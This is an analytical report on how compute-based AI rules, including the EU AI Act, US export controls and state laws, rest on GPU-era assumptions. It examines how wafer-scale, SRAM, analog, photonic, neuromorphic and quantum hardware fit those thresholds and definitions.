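# GPU-Era Assumptions in the Rules That Govern AI Computing Power

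## The rules and the machine they describe

Several governments regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) partly by measuring the computing power behind it. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of arithmetic steps to train. California and New York use a similar count to decide which models their AI safety laws cover. The United States restricts chip exports according to a score for calculating speed, and has separate restrictions on the memory that feeds such chips and on the means of making them.

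Officials wrote most of these measures from 2022 onwards, when nearly all large-scale AI training took place in data centres with thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), or similar chips, on a fast network. The measures fit that kind of machine best, but engineers are also building computers that work quite differently, some of which calculate inside their own memory or with light. Whether the existing measures would fit those machines depends on definitions and arithmetic that differ from one rule to the next.

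### How a GPU cluster trains a model

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. Text enters the model as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a list of numbers. To process a token, the computer multiplies that list by one matrix after another, with some steps in between that take less computation. During training, the computer predicts the next token and measures the error. It then works backwards through the same matrices to find how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It does this for trillions of tokens. Working backwards is also mostly matrix multiplication, so matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computation.

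Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is the first input times the first weight, plus the second input times the second weight, and so on. The computation repeats one step, which multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate (MAC) and write it D = A × B + C, where A is the input, B the weight, C the running total and D the new total. By convention a MAC counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million weights, so passing one token through it takes 100 million MACs, or 200 million operations.

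Most of these steps do not depend on each other's results, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do them side by side. Manufacturers had built GPUs that way to draw images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers' first use of GPUs for training. Today's data-centre GPUs contain dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication. The number of these circuits that fit on a chip depends on the size of its transistors, which depends on the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology used to make the chip.

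Some rules measure the amount of work done, in floating-point operations (FLOP), and others measure speed, in operations per second (FLOP/s). The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Its theoretical speed is 10^19 operations per second. If it runs for 100 days at 40% of that speed, it will do about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Regulators call this total training compute.

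President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a floating-point number as an integer of fixed precision scaled by an exponent. In decimal, for example, 6.25 is 625 × 10⁻². The exponent lets a few digits cover both very large and very small values. Plain integers have no exponent and need simpler circuits. Both kinds of number occupy a fixed number of binary digits, called the bit length. Scientific simulations often use 64 bits. Neural networks tolerate rounding error, so AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 16, and to 8 or fewer for part of the work. Halving the bit length roughly doubles the number of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) a typical GPU can do in a second, so a speed in operations per second means little unless the number format is also given.

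Besides doing arithmetic, a chip has to move the weights from memory to its arithmetic units, so manufacturers place stacks of memory dies, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the processor. Nvidia rates its H100, a GPU introduced in 2022, at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second on dense matrices (those in which the chip carries out every multiplication, even by zero). The memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so each byte must take part in nearly 300 operations to keep the arithmetic units busy.

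Whether that happens depends on the task. At 16 bits, the 100 million weights in the example above fill 200 million bytes. Passing one token through them takes 200 million operations, or one per byte, and the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory. Passing 1,000 tokens through together uses each weight 1,000 times and yields over 800 operations per byte, counting the inputs and outputs. Training can keep the chip busy because it handles tokens in large batches. When a chatbot writes for a single user, one token at a time, the speed of the memory limits how fast it can write.

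No single chip can hold the largest models. An H100 has 80 billion bytes of HBM, so a model with a trillion 16-bit weights needs 25 of them merely to store its weights, and training requires several times more space. Engineers split the matrices among chips, and they also run many copies of the model at once, each on its own share of the text. At every step the copies have to pool their corrections. For a model of 100 billion weights, one full set of 16-bit corrections is 200 billion bytes, which a link of 100 gigabits per second would take 16 seconds to carry. Engineers spread this traffic over many links and overlap it with calculation, but a slow network still limits how many chips can usefully work together. (Networks come rated in gigabits per second and chip connections usually in gigabytes, which are eight times larger. The rules use both.)

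### Why computing power attracted regulators

Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen researchers that included staff of OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the best-known case for regulating AI through computing power. They start by observing that the general performance of large models improves predictably as developers apply more compute. Data, algorithms and finished models matter too, but chips are physical objects and cannot be copied and passed on as easily.

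The paper then names four properties that make compute a practical target for governance. It is detectable, because large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a government can keep a chip, unlike an idea, from a buyer. It is quantifiable because, according to the paper, computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". And its supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The paper argues that governments could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the means to build it, and enforce rules against reckless projects.

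Of the four, the claim about measurement has aged worst. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU and US thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, which neither jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking. Counting operations on a chip is feasible in principle, since Nvidia's H100 already contains performance counters that track them. But these counters exist for debugging, and software can access them, so they would be poor evidence against a developer determined to cheat.

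The argument also assumes a particular kind of machine. The paper uses "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips, and it acknowledges that its focus on deep learning, an unusually compute-intensive branch of AI, biases it towards the conclusion that compute matters. Detectability depends on large buildings full of processors that use a lot of power. Supply-chain concentration depends on the factories that make the most advanced digital chips, and a machine that performed well when made with older manufacturing technology would weaken that concentration. The paper lists hardware progress among the things that could erode compute-based controls and recommends that governments periodically revisit which technologies they control, but it does not work out what such a review would examine.

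### The instruments and their status

The table lists each measure under audit and the parameter it relies on. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. An ECCN is an entry on its control list. Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's score for a chip, based on its MACs per second and their bit length.

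| Instrument | Parameter | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Training compute; speed, network and location of a cluster | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| BIS reporting proposal (September 2024) | Training compute; speed and network of a cluster | Never finalised |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Training compute | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
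| California SB 53 | Training compute | Signed September 2025; in effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Training compute | Signed December 2025, later amended; due to take effect 1 January 2027 |
| US chip controls (ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090) | TPP; performance density; until 2023, interconnect bandwidth | In force since October 2022; amended several times |
| US memory controls (ECCN 3A090.c) | Bandwidth of HBM relative to its area | In force since December 2024 |
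| US manufacturing controls | Process node; transistor count | In force; amended most recently in April and November 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Training compute behind model weights; TPP | Never enforced; mostly rescinded November 2026 |
| BIS licensing rule (January 2026) | TPP; total memory bandwidth | In effect since 15 January 2026 |
| BIS remote-access rule (November 2026) | TPP summed over a data centre | Interim final rule, in effect since 19 November 2026 |

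Executive Order 14110 has been revoked, but it still matters because it is the clearest place to study wording that remains law elsewhere. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) includes a letter in which President Trump informs Congress that Executive Order 14148 revoked it. (Ansari attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, issued the same month.) California's legislators had debated the order's approach before the revocation, and SB 53 uses its phrase "integer or floating-point operations" to define the models it covers.

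The order also produced some reporting. The proposal's text in the Federal Register (2024) records that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies developing the most capable models in January 2024, and proposes replacing that survey with quarterly reports. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a law firm's summary, the proposal set a network speed threshold three times the order's, less than a year after the order. The comment period for BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) closed on 11 October 2024. A month later, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the proposal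 as unfinished, and the order was revoked two months after that. BIS had relied on the Defense Production Act for its power to collect the information. The revocation did not affect that statute, so a later administration could try again.

The export controls have a more complicated history because BIS amends them in layers. The October 2023 rule kept but revised the China-wide licensing requirements of October 2022, according to ST&R's trade-law summary, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gave memory its own entry. The next month, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips belong under the strictest entry,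 3A090.a, unless the designer or packager qualifies for one of several exemptions. A final rule from BIS in April 2026 postponed a deadline attached to those exemptions.

Both 2026 rules in the table's last rows build on the chip score, but they serve different purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changes how officials judge applications to export some controlled chips from the United States to China and Macau, but not which chips are controlled. It replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Among other conditions, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

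The November rule deals with customers who use chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres abroad that provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, in line with a recent executive order. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that scheme. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rescission removes the control on model weights but keeps a few provisions, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing. The public may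 comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise the text.

### How to audit a parameter

An audit of these parameters has to establish first what officials measure, and then what the measurement is a proxy for. Regulators care about training compute because it roughly predicts what the finished model can do. A chip's score is a proxy for its usefulness in amassing training compute, and a process node is a proxy for the ability to make chips with high scores. Each of these relationships is a pattern that people observed in GPUs and the models trained on them. A parameter further removed from the model's capabilities, such as the process node, relies on more of these patterns.

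A rule can depend on GPUs in its wording, its measurement or its number. The wording depends on them when it covers only that kind of hardware. Executive Order 14110 defined a reportable cluster as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", so an equally powerful system spread over two sites fell outside it. The November 2026 rule also adds up the capacity of linked data centres. Definitions of "operation" raise a similar difficulty, because a device that multiplies by passing a current through a resistor handles neither integers nor floating-point numbers in the usual sense.

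An assumption in the measurement is harder to spot, because the text may look neutral. Calculating TPP requires a rate of MACs and a bit length, both of which appear on a GPU's data sheet. In a machine that represents values as continuous voltages, numbers have no bit length, so somebody has to choose an equivalent. Two honest engineers could choose differently, so the rule may well apply to the machine without producing a definite result.

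Even when a rule's unit makes sense for any computer, its threshold may be based on experience with GPUs. The January 2026 rule describes its subject as the H200 "and its equivalents", and gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below its ceilings. Those ceilings mark off a class of GPUs. A chip with a different balance between arithmetic and memory could do as much useful work as an H200 and still exceed one of them. Thresholds also become outdated even without new hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years.

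The three faults need different repairs. A government can change a number quickly if the statute or regulation allows it, and it can fix wording by amending a definition. A failed measurement needs a new metric and agreement on how to test for it. A single parameter may have all three faults.

The faults can lead to two errors. Hardware is wrongly missed when it can do what the regulator is worried about but falls outside the text or below the threshold. It is wrongly caught when it meets the threshold but cannot do that work. For example, a processor might perform an enormous number of very simple operations but be unable to train a large model. Which cases count as errors depends on the parameter's purpose, so it is not an error that a low-power hearing-aid chip escapes the export controls. The first error reduces a government's security or knowledge. The second imposes licences and paperwork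 on harmless work, contrary to the advice of Sastry and colleagues that compute governance should leave non-AI computing alone. A broader definition will usually reduce the first error but increase the second.

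## Computers that do not work like GPU clusters

The alternatives to GPU clusters differ widely in what they can do, so a gap in the rules would matter more for some than for others. Engineers have trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on one of them. Others have run only small networks, and a few exist mainly as prototypes.

Google's tensor processing units and Amazon's Trainium chips are not GPUs, but they fit the rules about as well as GPUs do because they multiply dense matrices with digital circuits, keep the weights in HBM and work by the thousand over fast networks. Google trained Gemini models on its chips. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), Amazon's Project Rainier uses roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips to train and run Anthropic's Claude models. The machines below differ from these chips and GPUs in where they keep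 their data or in what physically does the multiplying.

Most of these designs are meant to avoid moving data. According to Patel and Singh, fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an arithmetic operation on the chip takes a few picojoules. Those figures come from an older generation of chips, but the imbalance remains. When a GPU generates text for a single user, fetching the model's weights takes most of the energy and time.

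### Digital chips with the memory on board

The most conventional remedy is to put more memory on the chip. Static random-access memory (SRAM) stores each bit in a few transistors right next to the arithmetic circuits. It is much faster than HBM but much bulkier, so an ordinary chip has room for only a few hundred megabytes. As in a GPU, digital circuits perform multiply-accumulate operations on numbers of a definite bit length.

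Cerebras Systems, an American company, gets more room by using a whole silicon wafer as one processor. Chipmakers normally cut each wafer into many chips, but Cerebras keeps it as a single processor of 46,225 square millimetres, the Wafer-Scale Engine 3. According to the prospectus for the company's stock-market flotation in May 2026, the processor has 900,000 cores and 44 billion bytes of SRAM with a combined bandwidth of 21 × 10^15 bytes per second. The cores share no pool of memory. Each has 48 kilobytes of its own and exchanges 32-bit messages with its four neighbours, according to *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026).

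This changes the balance between arithmetic and memory. Cerebras rates the processor at 125 petaFLOPS, or 125 × 10^15 operations per second, on 16-bit numbers. Divided by the bandwidth, that is about six operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy, compared with nearly 300 on an H100. Patel and Singh note that the 125 petaFLOPS refers to sparse processing and that Cerebras has published no dense equivalent, so the number of operations per byte must be even lower for dense matrices.

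The prospectus puts traffic between cores at 214 petabits per second, while the stencil paper puts it at 215 petabytes per second, about eight times as much. If each of 900,000 cores sent 32 bits to four neighbours a billion times a second, the total would be about 115 petabits per second. That is much closer to the prospectus's figure, so petabits is almost certainly the right unit.

A large model in training does not fit on a Cerebras wafer, since 70 billion 16-bit weights alone fill 140 billion bytes. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), which used the company's previous generation of machines, lists 40 billion bytes of SRAM per machine and describes how Cerebras stores the whole model in a separate memory service called MemoryX. A network called SwarmX sends the weights layer by layer to every wafer, and each wafer applies them to its own share of the text. SwarmX then adds up the corrections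 from all the wafers, and MemoryX updates the weights. Engineers therefore never have to split the model's matrices among chips, as they do on a GPU cluster.

The method depends on large batches, as GPU training does. Cerebras and two partners in the United Arab Emirates used it to train Jais 2, an Arabic and English model. Their report, *Jais 2* (2025), gives an initial batch of 960 texts for the larger version, each up to 8,192 tokens long, or nearly 7.9 million tokens in all. If 64 wafers split such a batch, each weight sent to a wafer would be used for about 120,000 tokens.

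Jais 2 is the best evidence that wafer-scale machines can train a large model. According to Cerebras's own account, *Jais 2* (2025), the developers trained the 70-billion-parameter version from scratch on 2.6 trillion tokens, using two clusters of 64 machines. The usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. The same method gives 6.3 × 10^24 for Meta's Llama 3 model of equal size, and public estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are around 10^25. Wafer-scale training therefore works at a scale that the leading developers passed years ago, and nothing in the design obviously stops it from going further. Cerebras also states that many customers have trained models over ten times faster than on comparable GPUs, but this claim comes from a document written to sell shares.

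The company's growth, however, comes mainly from running models. To run a model, it loads all the weights into the processor's SRAM, spread over several wafers (at least four for Jais 2 at 16 bits), whereas in training the same hardware keeps them outside the processor. OpenAI has agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras machines in a deal valued in the prospectus at more than $20 billion. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft have also become customers, and that unfilled orders stood at $26 billion at the end of the third quarter.

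Groq, another American company, uses many chips of ordinary size. Its language processing unit (LPU) has no HBM, and its software works out in advance where every number will be at every moment, so the chips spend no time on scheduling as they run. Each first-generation chip had only about 230 million bytes of SRAM. Patel and Singh report that running a 70-billion-parameter model took about 576 chips in nine racks. Together, those chips hold only 132 billion bytes, too little for the model's weights at 16 bits, so the operators must have stored at least some of the weights in a shorter format.

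Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, for a reported $20 billion, and hired its core engineers. Nvidia lists 500 million bytes of SRAM and a bandwidth of 150 trillion bytes per second for the resulting chip, the Groq 3 LPU. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq’s LPX to Break Into Inference* adds a speed of 1.2 petaFLOPS at 8 bits, or eight operations per byte of bandwidth. A full rack of 256 chips has 128 billion bytes of memory, less than half the 288 billion on a single Rubin, the Nvidia GPU that CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* compares it with. Nvidia therefore sells the two together for inference, the running of finished models. The GPUs read the user's prompt, and the LPUs speed up writing the answer. Independent benchmarks are very recent. The first for a whole rack appeared a day before Nvidia's talk at the Hot Chips conference, according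 to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026).

### IBM's NorthPole and its language-model test

NorthPole, a research chip from IBM, belongs with these machines, though writers often class it as neuromorphic because the brain inspired its design. It is a digital chip with 22 billion transistors, made on a 12-nanometre process that was already old at the time. Each of its 256 cores has 0.75 megabytes of SRAM beside a circuit that multiplies matrices of 8-, 4- or 2-bit integers. IBM states the chip's capacity in operations per clock cycle, so calculating its speed requires multiplying by the clock rate. At 4 bits, the capacity is 4,096 operations per cycle for each core, or about a million for the chip.

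In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on a single server with 16 NorthPole cards. The model was a shortened relative of IBM's Granite code-writing model, with 14 layers instead of 36. Each layer ran on its own card, and the output stage used the other two. The weights stayed on the cards, so only a short list of numbers had to travel from one card to the next. The server handled 28 users at a time, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer.

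The 16 cards drew 672 watts and produced 28,356 tokens per second. The IBM team ran the same model on four types of Nvidia GPU. These are some of the results:

| Chip | Users at once | Tokens per second per card | Milliseconds between one user's tokens | Tokens per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 406 | 2.46 | 0.58 |
| H100 | 16 | 3,347 | 4.78 | 4.78 |
| L4 (a low-power GPU) | 64 | 1,381 | 46.34 | 19.18 |
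| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 1,772 | 0.99 | 42.19 |

IBM's headline figure, a 72.7-fold advantage in tokens per second per watt, compares NorthPole serving 28 users with an H100 serving one. When 16 users share the H100, the advantage falls to about 8.8-fold. Against an L4 with 64 users it is 2.2-fold, although each of those users waits 47 times as long for a token as a NorthPole user. The IBM team could not measure the GPUs' power at different loads, so they assumed the H100 drew 700 watts throughout. They acknowledge that this may understate the GPUs' efficiency.

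The number formats differed as well. All the chips stored the weights in 4 bits. NorthPole also used 4 bits for nearly all the values it multiplied by those weights, whereas the GPUs used 16, because the team knew of no Nvidia software for an all-4-bit model. This favours NorthPole, especially with many users. With one user, an H100 mainly has to read the weights, 1.5 billion bytes that its memory can deliver in about 0.45 milliseconds. It also reads the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far. The model's dimensions imply a cache of about 0.12 billion bytes per user at 16 bits, so a shorter format would save little. With 64 users the cache grows to 7.5 billion bytes, five times the size of the weights, and the 16-bit format becomes a serious handicap. Equal formats would therefore narrow the gap mostly when there are many users, where it is already smallest.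 The H100 actually took 2.46 milliseconds, over five times as long as reading the weights requires, which suggests that software and other overheads explain much of the headline gap.

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) cites this test as evidence that thresholds based on operations overlook efficient brain-like hardware. The paper describes NorthPole as event-driven, meaning that it calculates only when a signal arrives, and gives the GPUs' weights as 16-bit. IBM's paper contradicts both statements. NorthPole saves energy, but its circuits perform ordinary multiplications, and its operations are as easy to count as those on other chips. Passing a token through the 3-billion-parameter model takes about 6 billion operations on both NorthPole and an H100.

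NorthPole did not train the model either. The IBM team first trained a 16-bit version on a trillion tokens, then used another 8.5 billion to adapt it to 4 bits, which lowered its score on a programming test by less than 0.01. They loaded the weights onto the cards only after this training. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a later prototype with 288 cards that can run a 70-billion-parameter model. The cores of all 288 cards together hold 55 billion bytes, less than the memory of one H100.

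### Multiplying inside the memory

The chips described so far put memory close to the arithmetic, while compute-in-memory does the arithmetic where the data is stored. Samsung and SK Hynix have made a cautious start by placing small digital processors beside the banks of cells in their memory chips. Samsung's processors can access 4.92 trillion bytes per second, four times what the chip's external connection can carry. But one SK Hynix chip performs only about 10^12 operations per second, roughly a thousandth of an H100's speed, and the processors take up space that could have held data. Patel and Singh expect such memory to assist GPUs rather than replace them.

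Analog compute-in-memory is more radical, because the memory cells themselves do the multiplication. Engineers store each weight as a cell's conductance, which is how easily the cell lets current through, and apply the input as a voltage. By Ohm's law, the current equals the voltage times the conductance. A cell of 10 microsiemens at 0.2 volts passes 2 microamperes, and one of 30 microsiemens at 0.1 volts passes 3. If both cells feed the same wire, it carries 5 microamperes, the sum of the two products. A 256-by-256 array performs 65,536 multiply-accumulates this way in one step, without moving any weights.

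The array produces its results as currents, and the converters that turn them back into digital numbers often use more space and energy than the array itself. Like GPU makers, makers of these chips report trillions of operations per second, often per watt. They count two operations for each cell that takes part, though the array does not add or multiply digits. They usually state precision as the number of bits the converters handle, which may exceed the precision the noisy cells can achieve.

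Training is much harder than running a finished model, because every round of corrections changes the weights. Judging by its batch sizes, Jais 2 would have needed about 165,000 to 330,000 rounds. Flash memory cells wear out after fewer rewrites than that. Other types last longer, but their conductance is difficult to set precisely and drifts afterwards. SRAM cells are easy to rewrite, but *Ouroboros* (2026) points out that they are too bulky to hold a large language model on a normal chip. That paper proposes a wafer full of SRAM compute-in-memory, but only for running models.

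Working analog chips have run much smaller networks. An IBM team reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had run a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five chips, using 140 million cells. In August 2026, Patel and Singh still described analog in-memory computing as early-stage.

### Calculating with light

Photonic processors multiply by controlling how much light gets through a device. The most common design uses an interferometer, which splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines them. The delay determines how much the two waves reinforce or cancel each other, and therefore what fraction of the light continues. A mesh of interferometers multiplies the incoming light signals by a matrix, and detectors at the far end read the result. Beams of different colours can carry separate calculations through the same mesh at once.

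Optical multiplication is fast and uses almost no energy, but Patel and Singh explain that the electronic circuits that turn each input into light and each output back into a number consume most of the energy. Noise also limits precision. The steps between matrix multiplications are difficult to do optically, so the signal usually returns to electronics for them. There is no practical optical memory either, so the chip still has to fetch the weights from electronic memory.

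Photonic chips, like analog memory, are usually rated in trillions of operations per second. In 2017 researchers demonstrated a photonic chip that recognised spoken vowels, and by 2021 two groups had reached trillions of operations per second. Lightmatter, an American company, reported in *Nature* in 2025 that its photonic processor had run standard image and language networks at 65.5 trillion operations per second, using a 16-bit format in which blocks of numbers share an exponent. That is about a fifteenth of an H100's 16-bit speed. The company did not train a large model on the processor.

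Patel and Singh cite a modelling study which found that optical computing saves energy mainly on large models and large batches, where each conversion between electrical and optical signals serves many multiplications. Frontier training has both. For now, though, the industry has instead invested in optical connections between electronic chips. Lightmatter's recent Passage M1000, for example, moves 114 trillion bits per second but does no arithmetic on them.

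### Chips that compute with spikes

Neuromorphic chips imitate the way nerve cells signal. Each artificial neuron keeps a running total. When a spike, a brief pulse, arrives over a connection, the neuron adds that connection's weight to the total. When the total crosses a threshold, the neuron sends out its own spike and resets the total. The weights are stored next to the neurons that use them. The chip saves energy because it does no work where no spikes arrive. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and 2% of them spike, the chip does 20 additions, whereas a GPU would do 1,000 multiply-accumulates.

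The spikes in a single time step carry little information, however, so a spiking network may need many steps to match one pass through an ordinary network. At 50 steps, the neuron in the example is back to 1,000 additions. Patel and Singh report this problem with the most common shortcut, converting a network already trained in the usual way. Researchers can instead train with spikes from the start, usually on GPUs. Because a spike either happens or does not, there is no smooth slope for calculating corrections, so they have to substitute an approximate one.

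Makers have traditionally described neuromorphic chips by their number of neurons and synapses (connections). Intel's Hala Point, which Sandia National Laboratories in the United States received in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 chips. China's Darwin Monkey has over two billion neurons and draws only about 2,000 watts. Kashif and colleagues found performance reported variously in synaptic operations per second, joules per inference and spikes per neuron, which made comparison impossible. A consortium has since proposed replacing these measures with NeuroBench, a common set of tasks and measurements.

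Spiking language models are still small. The largest version of SpikeGPT, a fully spiking model, has 216 million parameters, and Patel and Singh say the largest such models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those in ordinary use. The most impressive energy figures come from tiny tasks. Kashif and colleagues cite a measurement of 0.0025 millijoules for Intel's Loihi 2 chip to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on a GPU, but a GPU working on one small image leaves almost all its circuits idle. Researchers have trained a small digit-recognition network on neuromorphic hardware itself, but no neuromorphic chip can run or train a frontier language model.

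### Random bits and quantum bits

Probabilistic chips use the random noise that digital engineers try to suppress. Their basic element is a bit that keeps flipping between 0 and 1, and an input sets the fraction of time it spends at 1. In a common version, that fraction is 1/(1 + e^(−I)), where I is the input, so the bit is at 1 half the time when I is 0 and about 88% of the time when I is 2. Engineers connect many of these bits so that each one influences its neighbours. The weights are the strengths of these connections, and the network drifts towards combinations of 0s and 1s that fit them well. Reading the bits at intervals gives random samples from a probability distribution, which some image-generating models need. Thermodynamic chips work similarly but use continuous voltages in noisy circuits, and can also solve certain matrix problems by settling into equilibrium.

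The natural units for measuring this hardware are samples per second and joules per sample. In October 2025 Extropic, an American start-up, estimated, largely by modelling a chip of this kind, that it could generate small pictures of clothing with about a ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU needs. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is a poor match for this hardware because it consists of exact matrix multiplications with one random choice at the end. Developers would have to invent a different kind of model and show that it performed as well at scale.

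Quantum computers are not a near-term substitute for GPUs in training either. They store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until measured, and this lets them solve certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, in far fewer steps. Nobody has shown a comparable gain for training a large language model. Training passes trillions of tokens through billions of weights, and a quantum computer has to load this data piece by piece, which can take as much time as the algorithm saves. Reading out billions of updated weights would also take a vast number of repetitions, because measuring a qubit yields a single bit and destroys the combination. Error correction requires many physical qubits for each reliable one and makes each operation far slower than a GPU's.

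### Distance from frontier training

The table lists the machines from nearest to furthest. The order below the first two rows is partly a judgement. Analog and photonic chips could in principle do the multiplications in today's models, so they rank above machines that would need a new kind of model, though the reverse order would also be reasonable. Only the first row describes hardware that has trained a large language model.

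| Type | Where the weights sit | Unit makers report | Furthest result by late 2026 | Main obstacle to frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer-scale digital (Cerebras) | External memory in training; SRAM when running a model | PetaFLOPS, sparse | Trained a 70-billion-parameter model with about 10^24 operations | No public example at frontier scale |
| Smaller SRAM-based digital chips (Groq, NorthPole) | SRAM | FLOP/s; operations per cycle | Run 70-billion-parameter models across hundreds of chips | Too little memory; designed for inference |
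| Analog compute-in-memory | The cells that multiply | Equivalent operations per second, often per watt | Ran networks with tens of millions of weights | Imprecise, slow rewriting of weights |
| Photonic processors | Electronic memory | Equivalent operations per second | Ran standard image and language networks | Conversion costs, noise, no optical memory |
| Neuromorphic (spiking) | Beside each neuron | Neurons, synapses, synaptic operations, joules per inference | Small language models; on-chip training of digit recognition | No proven way to train spiking models at scale |
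| Probabilistic and thermodynamic | Connections between noisy elements | Samples per second, joules per sample | Prototypes and simulations on small problems | Needs a different kind of model |
| Quantum | No practical scheme for billions of weights | Qubits, error rates | No large language model trained | No known speed-up for the task; slow input and output |

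## Counting the operations used to train a model

A training-compute threshold applies to a finished model, and in practice the total depends on what legally counts as an operation and how the developer counts. The type of hardware should not matter in principle, because a wafer-scale chip, a GPU cluster and an optical processor would all have to carry out the same multiplications to train the same network on the same text.

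### The thresholds

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk specific to the most capable models and serious enough to affect the whole EU market. Providers must evaluate and secure these models, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless its provider shows otherwise.

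The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from a written prompt. A recital of the Act mentions models with at least a billion parameters, so the Commission looked at eight widely used models of roughly that size, whose training had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its earlier examples, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

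The threshold of 10^23 operations is only indicative. A model limited to transcribing speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an exceptionally versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 may qualify as general-purpose.

US rules usually set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (later rounds of training that adapt a model or reward it for good answers) as well as the original run. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models.

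SB 53 requires less of developers than the EU does. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the law aims to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. If the threshold wrongly misses a model, the state therefore mainly loses information.

### What counts as an operation

Article 3(67) of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Executive Order 14110 had used the same words a year earlier, and both texts describe these numbers as real numbers that computers "typically" represent as scaled integers. The order also defined an integer operation as one "involving only integers", and its threshold covered both kinds of operation, whereas the EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations.

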